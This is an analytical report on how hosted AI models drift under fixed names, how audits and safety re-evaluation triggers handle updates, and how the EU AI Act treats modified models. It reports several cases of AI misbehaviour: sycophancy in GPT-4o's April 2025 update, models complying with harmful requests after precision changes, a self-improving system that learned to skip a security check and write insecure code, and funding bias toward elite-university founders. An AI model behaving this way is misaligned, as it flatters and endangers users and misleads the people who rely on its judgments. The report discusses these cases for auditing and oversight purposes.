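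The requests were identical, so the variation probably came from OpenAI's side. But Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed the labels without comparing the answers. The published totals also cover the two months as a whole, so a reader cannot tell how many values were in use at the same time and how many replaced earlier ones.

The data strongly support the paper's conclusion that the field is not a stable reference. The paper also claims that the figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. But labels alone cannot show that the configurations were "materially different", which the paper's definition of instability requires.

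### A bias that outlasted the models

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined model behavior directly to see whether a bias audit still describes a model a year later. In the experiment, a language model acts for an investment fund. It reads a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. The founders differ only in their names, which suggest a gender and an origin, and in their universities. The elite universities are Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others are Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

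Facchini ran the experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and made 248,400 calls in all to models from five developers. Each run used 216 founder profiles, each 25 times, for 5,400 calls. The preference for elite universities was useful for the study because it was large and every model seemed to have it. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair.

In all 16 runs with the original pitch, founders from elite universities got more money on average. In October, Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

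Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. The prompts were identical to the byte, but the average gap between elite and other founders had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966. Facchini mostly reports such gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of the amounts. On this measure, the elite preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a preference for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the run five weeks later, the elite preference was 0.38, so this model's results did not seem to vary much between runs.

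Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). None of the individual changes was significant in the stricter analysis, which corrects for testing nine effects at once and allows for the experiment having used only 36 founder names, however many calls it made. The study therefore gives good evidence that the pattern changed, but does not establish that the elite preference in particular became smaller.

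Public records also cannot show why the behavior changed between the two runs. Facchini did not record the model name that the API returned in 2025, and no billing record for this model survives from that time, so the belief that the calls reached gpt-4.1 is based on the program that made them. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 163 backend labels for the same snapshot in the spring between the runs, but Facchini did not record the labels, so nobody can link one to the change in behavior.

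Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. In five weeks its elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap grew by about €34,000, while the API returned the same model name. This change was significant in the stricter analysis, but Facchini repeated the run only once and could not tell whether the change was lasting or ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. An auditor should therefore repeat a test several times in one period before concluding anything from a difference between two months.

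The models that replaced the retired ones also favored elite founders, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor V4-Pro funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

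### How audit evidence expires

Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring. How long an audit stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers decides when its model changes, so it knows when an old audit stops applying. A customer of a hosted model doesn't control those changes, so the evidence about one version can expire without the customer noticing, even if every later version has the same bias.

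The theory distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the developer serves it differently, for example with a new filter. In product drift, the model's name starts to refer to a different model or stops working. On 8 October, for example, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in its change log, but an auditor who looked only at the API's responses would not have learned of it.

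Facchini suggests that auditors could test a whole class of models across many versions, or that regulators could require developers to keep fixed versions stable, give notice of changes and identify the model in every response. Testing a class can support a general claim (such as that language models tend to favor founders from elite universities), but it cannot replace a functional audit of one release. Even if auditors knew that most models refuse fewer harmful requests in Portuguese, they would still have to test M to find out whether it meets its 95% requirement.

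The theory fits the data, but the study is not a strong test of it. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the results from September 2025 and September 2026. The experiments also cover only one of the four possible combinations, the one in which a whole class of models shares a property and someone else controls the model.

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents and contracts of the five developers and Together AI, as the only human coder, with help from a language model. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes. Notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months and appear in ordinary documentation, which the company can edit. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, Mistral and OpenAI had each stated six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy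 allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either reason applied.

Anthropic promises not to change its fixed model versions, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it disclosed that the safety filter was new and the weights were the same. An auditor could use that date to decide which older results about the filter no longer apply.

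OpenAI says its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it does not date each change. Since Ristea and Mavroudis saw at least 37 labels per model name in two months, most new labels probably reflect something smaller than the changes OpenAI describes. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the snapshot that Facchini retested, on 14 January 2027, so customers have little time left to investigate it.

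## Classifying changes and deciding when to test again

When a developer changes a model, someone has to decide which old safety results still apply and which tests to run again. Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and a service like M can change every week. Engineers in older fields therefore sort changes into classes before making them. The equivalent for AI models is a re-evaluation trigger, a rule that specifies which changes require new safety tests.

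### Major and minor changes in defense programs

Defense programs divide engineering changes into Class I (major) and Class II (minor). By the usual test, a change is Class I if it affects an item's form, fit, function or interfaces. Form covers physical properties such as size and weight, fit is whether the item still connects to the parts around it, and function is what the item does. A change is also Class I if it affects safety, makes the delivered manuals wrong, requires work on units already in service, or alters the contract's price or schedule. All other changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a drawing, are Class II.

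Suppose a contractor wants to give a radar a new power supply that is two kilograms heavier and runs hotter. This is a Class I change, so the government's change board has to approve it. Engineers would probably have to recheck the radar's weight, cooling and electrical interference, but not the wording of its menus.

The contractor can approve a Class II change itself, but a government representative normally checks that the change belongs in that class, because the contractor has a reason to call a change minor: Class II changes are quicker and cheaper. The Department of Defense expects the contractor's release system to hold back any Class I change to a government-approved document until the government agrees. An approved Class I change then goes into all units or into complete blocks of them.

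A part also needs a new number when its old and new versions are not interchangeable. To be interchangeable, parts must perform alike as well as fit. Under this rule, GM's revised ignition switch would have needed a new number, and so would an updated model that keeps its old API name but behaves differently.

These classes are harder to apply to AI models. An engineer can usually predict which of a radar's properties a new power supply will affect, but nobody can reliably predict the effects of training that changes billions of weights. AI developers also have no government representative to question their choice of class.

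### Triggers at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page in early December. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

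A weaker safety filter would not set off either of these triggers, because the model would be no more capable. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as the latest Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. An outsider might therefore not learn about a weaker filter until several months after it went into service.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models that the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in ability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

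The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, describes how the company meets its legal duties. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI reassesses a model's risks and updates the model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

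OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model. These evaluations are optional, so an auditor cannot count a skipped one as a violation of OpenAI's own rules.

These rules could change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

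Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also runs early-warning tests, with alert levels low enough to leave time to respond before a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once had numerical triggers for retesting. Anthropic's was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or three months of further training. It later extended the three months to six because the shorter period had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. OpenAI's trigger was a doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning.

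A compute threshold is easy to audit, but it misses changes such as a new system prompt or filter because they need almost no training. The current rules can cover more kinds of change, but they depend on words such as "significantly" and "materially", which each company interprets for itself. If no new analysis appears after an update, outsiders cannot tell whether the company judged the change insignificant or never considered it. Developers could fix this with little effort by recording a decision and its reasons for every change, even minor ones.

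### Triggers based on measured behavior

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms like "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
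| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, inference budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A capability trigger could also lead regulators to reconsider who is legally responsible for the model. Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviors should count and how much drift is too much.

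The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because a developer knows when it has replaced a filter. The other two need measurements, so a developer has to run some tests after every change to find out whether it must run the rest. The first tests could be a short, automated set of prompts, and the developer could run slow tests, such as expert sessions, only for changes that fail them.

The list of components omits the numerical precision of the cache and the type of chip, even though reducing cache precision made some models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. A developer could change either one without disclosing it, unless the capability or drift tests detected the change.

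Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers may optimize for the test prompts while the model changes in other ways. They expect that changing the prompts or keeping them private would reduce this problem but not remove it. They think developers will resist the proposal because it would add costs and make it harder to update models freely. They reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have rules on reporting and retesting changes.

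### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to let makers of medical devices update AI software without a new application each time. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without returning for permission. The agency's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts:

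- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they might affect one another.

A manufacturer might sell software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for two more cameras, provided each new version finds at least 90% of cases in a test on 1,000 new patients. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it found only 88%. It also could not release a version that looked for glaucoma as well, because the device must keep its intended use.

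M's developer could adopt a similar plan for its safety filter. An outside auditor might agree in advance that the developer can retrain the filter every month if each new version catches at least 99% of weapons requests in each supported language and blocks no more than 1% of harmless requests. Urgent fixes would then be quick, and the auditor would only need to check that the developer had followed the plan.

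The approach suits a filter because a filter has a narrow job and a clear measure of success. Writing a plan would be much harder for new post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on large amounts of text. A general chatbot has no single intended use, and post-training can change behavior that nobody thought to include in the plan.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

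OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The short one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April 2025, and the fuller one, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, followed on 2 May.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch a year earlier. For such updates, staff often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update included adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal (a score the model learns to raise during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

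Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's review before a release included automated tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a small A/B test. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and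 released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old version, the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, and the old version again.

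Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

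In defense terms, OpenAI had treated a Class I change partly like a Class II change, based on a prediction about its effects. Abraham and Bucknall's triggers might not have corrected the mistake. A fixed set of refusal prompts would probably have shown little change, and the triggers do not count new weights as a component change. The drift trigger would have been most likely to catch the update, but it requires only new documentation. A simpler rule would be to treat all new post-training as major, whatever the developer expects it to do.

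### How many prompts a comparison needs

More prompts would not have helped OpenAI if none of them tested for sycophancy. When a test measures the right behavior, adding prompts lets it detect smaller changes.

Suppose M gives a harmful answer to 1% of a certain type of request, and the developer wants to know if an update has doubled that rate. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, the number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

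n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 1% and 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, about 23,500 prompts per version are needed.

M's developer tested the shorter system prompt with 400 harmful requests. With 400 requests per version, it would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 1% to 2%. It would have had an 80% chance if the rate had risen to about 4%.

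The developer can save effort by giving both versions the same prompts. If the new version fails wherever the old one did and also fails on another 1% of prompts, about 800 prompts are enough, and the developer would expect about eight new failures. Even six new failures with no old ones fixed would be convincing, because chance would produce a result that one-sided in only one of 32 tests. If the update also fixes some old failures, the developer needs more prompts.

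A perfect score can also hide a difference between versions. If a model fails none of n independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, by the same formula as for sampling servers. For 300 prompts, that limit is about 1%, so two versions could both pass all 300 even if one fails five times as often as the other.

These figures assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Testers often write one request and then reword it several times, and a model that fails one wording is more likely to fail the others. If each request has m wordings and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective number of prompts is

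n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ten wordings per request and a correlation of 0.3, 2,300 prompts provide about as much evidence as 620 independent ones.

It is better to require evidence that an update has not raised the failure rate by more than a stated margin than to approve it whenever a test finds no significant difference. The second rule rewards poor testing because a small test is easier to pass than a large one. Under the first, a developer that tests too few prompts will usually fail to get its update approved. If both versions have a true failure rate of 1%, the developer needs about 1,200 prompts per version for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rise is under one percentage point.

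### Small changes that add up

A series of minor changes can amount to a major one. Suppose M's developer calls an update major if it raises the failure rate by more than one percentage point over the previous version. The tested baseline fails 1% of the time, and each of the next five updates adds 0.3 points. Every update counts as minor, but after the fifth the rate is 2.5%. If the developer had compared each update with the baseline, the fourth would have counted as major, because it brought the rate to 2.2%.

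Comparing with the baseline also makes the increase easier to detect. It takes nearly 20,000 prompts per version to detect a rise from 1% to 1.3%, but only about 1,200 to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it helps identify which update caused a problem. To make the baseline comparison, the developer has to keep the baseline version runnable, and should adopt a new baseline only after repeating the full safety tests.

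The FDA has a similar rule for devices that went through its most common route to market. A manufacturer deciding whether a change needs a new application should compare the device with the version the agency last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. In its six-monthly check, OpenAI similarly asks whether a model's abilities have changed since the last update to its report.

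Comparing only the latest two versions of a system can miss a fault that both share. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on an AI system that rewrites its own instructions. Researchers gave it practice tasks that led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

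A developer should also repeat the full tests after a set time or number of changes, even if no single trigger has been met. Anthropic's old rule about accumulated training served this purpose, and its regular Risk Reports now partly serve it.

### Updates with guaranteed limits

It would be better still to know before an update that it cannot cause a particular kind of harm. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of possible weights in which the model is certain to meet a chosen requirement. They call it a locally invariant domain. If φ measures how badly a model with weights θ′ does on an example, and δ is the worst acceptable average, then a region T qualifies if

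E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the examples x and their correct answers y.

For example, a toy model might have one weight, currently 2.0, and be at least 95% accurate whenever that weight is between 1.8 and 2.3. If training moves the weight to 2.5, the method moves it back to 2.3, the nearest safe value. If the model then learns a second task that needs a weight between 2.1 and 2.6, later updates must keep the weight between 2.1 and 2.3 to satisfy both requirements.

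This approach would solve the accumulation problem for the chosen requirement. The limits do not depend on the training data or method, so making a hundred small updates within the region is as safe as making one. The approach also resembles an FDA plan, because the developer approves a range of changes in advance.

Finding the largest safe region exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for simpler shapes, such as boxes, that they can prove are safe. A box may be too small to allow useful training, and each added requirement can shrink it further. The developer also has only a sample of examples, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than certainty.

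The method matched or beat common ways of preserving earlier skills in experiments that included recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small images, detecting hate speech and adapting models to other languages. These tasks have much clearer measures of success than a chatbot's behavior. A guarantee about average performance could also hide a serious failure. If 1% of the examples were in Portuguese, a model could fail all of them and still be 99% accurate. The method covers only the weights, so it would not protect M against a bad filter or system prompt. For now, it looks more useful for a small classifier, such as a safety filter, than for a frontier model.

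### Six typical changes

For M, a reasonable policy would let the engineering team approve minor changes, with someone from another team checking the classification. The head of safety would approve major ones. If the classification is uncertain, the change should count as major. The table applies these rules to six common changes.

| Change | Class | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fix: a new rule to block one known jailbreak | Minor, if it does not block noticeably more harmless requests | The jailbreak and variations on it, plus harmful and harmless requests in every supported language |
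| Edit to the system prompt | Major if it affects safety instructions, otherwise minor | The same refusal prompts for the old and new versions, on every surface that uses the prompt |
| New type of chip or serving software | Minor if replayed answers match apart from normal rounding differences, otherwise major | Replay of past requests and a short set of safety prompts |
| Lower precision for the weights or cache | Major | Refusal and jailbreak tests on the exact version users will get |
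| New tool or larger inference budget | Major | Dangerous-ability tests with the tool or budget available, plus refusal tests |
| New post-training | Major | Full safety tests and hands-on testing, with authority to block the release on testers' impressions |

The developer should compare every version with the tested baseline, even after minor changes. In an emergency, it can release a filter fix first and finish the tests within days. M's June update replaced the whole filter, so it would have counted as a major change rather than a filter fix. Even the tests for a minor fix would have included Portuguese and could have exposed the problem before any users got the new filter.

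## When an updated model counts as a new model in law

How a developer classifies a change determines which tests it repeats, while the change's legal class determines whether the product needs a new assessment and which company is responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act, which already applies in part, has the most detailed rules. It has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products with a purpose such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and may be built into thousands of products. The same update can create a new system under the first set of rules and leave the model legally unchanged under the second.

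### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which covers eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside approval, such as some medical devices, or is itself such a product. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. The assessment then serves as the baseline for judging later changes to the system.

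Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer or another company makes the change, it becomes the new provider under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally give it information and technical access.

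A new assessment may not require repeating all the earlier work. The Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, allows a manufacturer to keep its old tests and documents for anything the change did not affect. Defense programs follow the same principle when they retest only what a design change affects.

Article 43(4) also exempts a change from the new assessment if the system keeps learning after release and the provider set out the change in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start but lets more updates through later. An auditor therefore can't classify a change from the change record alone,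 because the classification also depends on what the provider wrote before the first sale.

### A hiring tool and a hospital

In CERRE's hiring example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

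CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how well the system works for different demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor supplied.
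- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version.

Changing the cut-off involves no new code or training data, but it changes who gets interviews. It is the same kind of change as raising the blocking score of M's safety filter from 0.8 to 0.9. Replacing the model is a much larger technical change, yet it might not count as substantial if the vendor planned for it in the initial assessment.

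The hospital in CERRE's other example has four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of dying or having serious complications after surgery. System B suggests doses of anesthetic, and System C warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse. Systems B and C both use A's risk rating. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output.

A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had described this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But C uses tight alarm limits for patients whom A rates as high-risk and looser ones for the rest. If A now rates some patients lower, C may warn staff about them later than before, although nobody has changed C.

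Each of the four systems could pass its own physical audit the day after the update. A defense program would have been more likely to catch the problem, because it classifies a change that affects an interface with another item as Class I. The Act's definition has no such test, and CERRE notes that it is unclear where in such a chain the modification took place or who should be responsible for it.

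### A new purpose with the same software

A product can also become high-risk even if nobody has changed its software. Suppose a company connects to a general-purpose chat system through its API, sends it a job description and a stack of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose. The position is less clear if HR staff only ask a general office assistant to summarize CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

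A provider's description of its product can also affect the product's legal status. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines from May treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. M's developer might therefore change the chatbot's legal status by deleting such an exclusion from the instructions for use. M's release manifest does not include those instructions, so an auditor who has to judge legal status should save dated copies of them.

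In an A/B test, a provider gives some existing users an updated version, which might count as testing the new version or as already deploying it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If this counts as deployment, the provider of a high-risk system could need a new conformity assessment before any user sees the update. Article 60 offers a supervised route for testing high-risk systems on real people, with a registered plan and informed consent. CERRE found no such route for general-purpose models.

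The original provider may not hear about changes that others make, because the Act, as CERRE reads it, does not appear to require an outside modifier to notify the original provider. Without a contract that requires notice, the provider's records of what its customers are running could be wrong within weeks of the sale.

### Why the developer still has the same model

General-purpose models do not go through an initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline for judging a modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) instead rely mainly on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single calculation on a computer.

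A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious, large-scale harm. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission reads the lifecycle this broadly because techniques such as quantization, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and weight merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

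All three configurations in M's ledger are therefore the same model in law, as are the 16-bit original, the 8-bit copy that users get, and the April snapshot without refusals. A version released next year would be too, if the developer made it by training M further. This legal concept covers a family of snapshots and serving arrangements, so an auditor cannot use it to identify what the developer tested.

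The broad reading also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. An update released this month to a model from early 2025 would seem to keep the later deadline, while a model with a new pre-training run would have to comply at once. This gives developers a small reason to keep updating old models instead of training new ones.

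### The one-third rule for everyone else

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If M has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens, the total is

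6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The threshold is one third of M's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company that trains M on another 10 trillion tokens uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company becomes a provider. If M's own developer does the same training, the result still counts as the same model.

| Who trains M further | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Result under the criterion |
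|---|---|---|---|
| Outside company | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Becomes a provider |
| Outside company | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | Does not become a provider |
| M's developer | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Same model, same provider |
| Outside company that cannot learn or estimate M's compute | 4 × 10²⁴ | 7% | Becomes a provider |

The last row follows from a fallback rule for modifiers that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, which developers often keep secret. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A developer's decision to publish or withhold its compute figure can therefore determine whether another company becomes a provider.

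Which compute counts also depends on whether the model has systemic risk. If it does, as M does, the total includes computation that contributed to its abilities indirectly, such as generating private training data. A company that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, only the compute that directly updates the weights counts.

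Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which can change the result near the threshold. If the true figure for M were 7.8 × 10²⁵ instead of 6 × 10²⁵, the threshold would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, and the company that added 2.4 × 10²⁵ would fall below it. The rule also has no provision for adding up modifications by different companies. Two companies could each add 25% in turn without either becoming a provider, even though together they would have increased M's training compute by half.

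When a customer fine-tunes M through the developer's API, it can be unclear which of them made the modification, because the customer chooses the examples but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

An outsider who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The outsider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks, which is much more work than the documentation.

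### Same model, new assessment

M's developer still has those duties when the updated version counts as the same model. A provider has to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, and the European Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider must also keep its technical documentation up to date. Under the lifecycle approach, it has to revise one file rather than start a new one for each update, as it would if each update counted as a new model.

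The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains more specific rules. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory whose model has systemic risk writes a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, through the secure channel described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

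Measure 7.6 of the Code is close to the rule in OpenAI's framework. The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include the kinds of causes OpenAI lists, as well as new tools and more computation when the model is used. Better test methods can also be grounds for an update, even if the model has not changed.

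If the cause is a deliberate change that the signatory plans to release, the signatory must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before the release. M's developer would almost certainly have to do this after adding 40% to M's training, and might have to after adding a web search tool, even though that requires no training.

The signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that match those in OpenAI's own framework. Each update includes a changelog, a version number and a date. The signatory normally has five business days after confirming an update to give the AI Office access to it.

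One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The signatory also has to know it well. It can then treat the newer model as similarly safe for a given risk under these conditions:

- It does not foresee materially different ways in which the harm could happen.
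- The newer model scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in the model or its safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

M with a new writing style might qualify with the June version as its reference, but a weaker filter would disqualify it even if every benchmark score stayed the same, because the safeguards would differ. A signatory does not need independent outside evaluators for a risk on which its model qualifies. The main weakness is the allowance for models from before the Code, some of which may never have been assessed as thoroughly as the Code now requires.

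The Code's rules on records would help a configuration auditor. The Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The Code's documentation form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash.

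The AI Office receives most of this material, and the public sees little of it. The lifecycle rule may also shorten the ten-year retention period for updates. Legally, a model reaches the market only once, so on a literal reading the ten years run from that date, and a developer could discard the records of an update made in the model's fourth year after only six years.

### Where the European rules stand

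Most of the rules on substantial modification do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

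The postponement adds another test. As Mayer Brown explains, the Act will cover most high-risk systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor of the retailer's hiring tool could stay outside the rules for years by making only modest updates, which would give it a reason to delay a safety improvement that required a major redesign.

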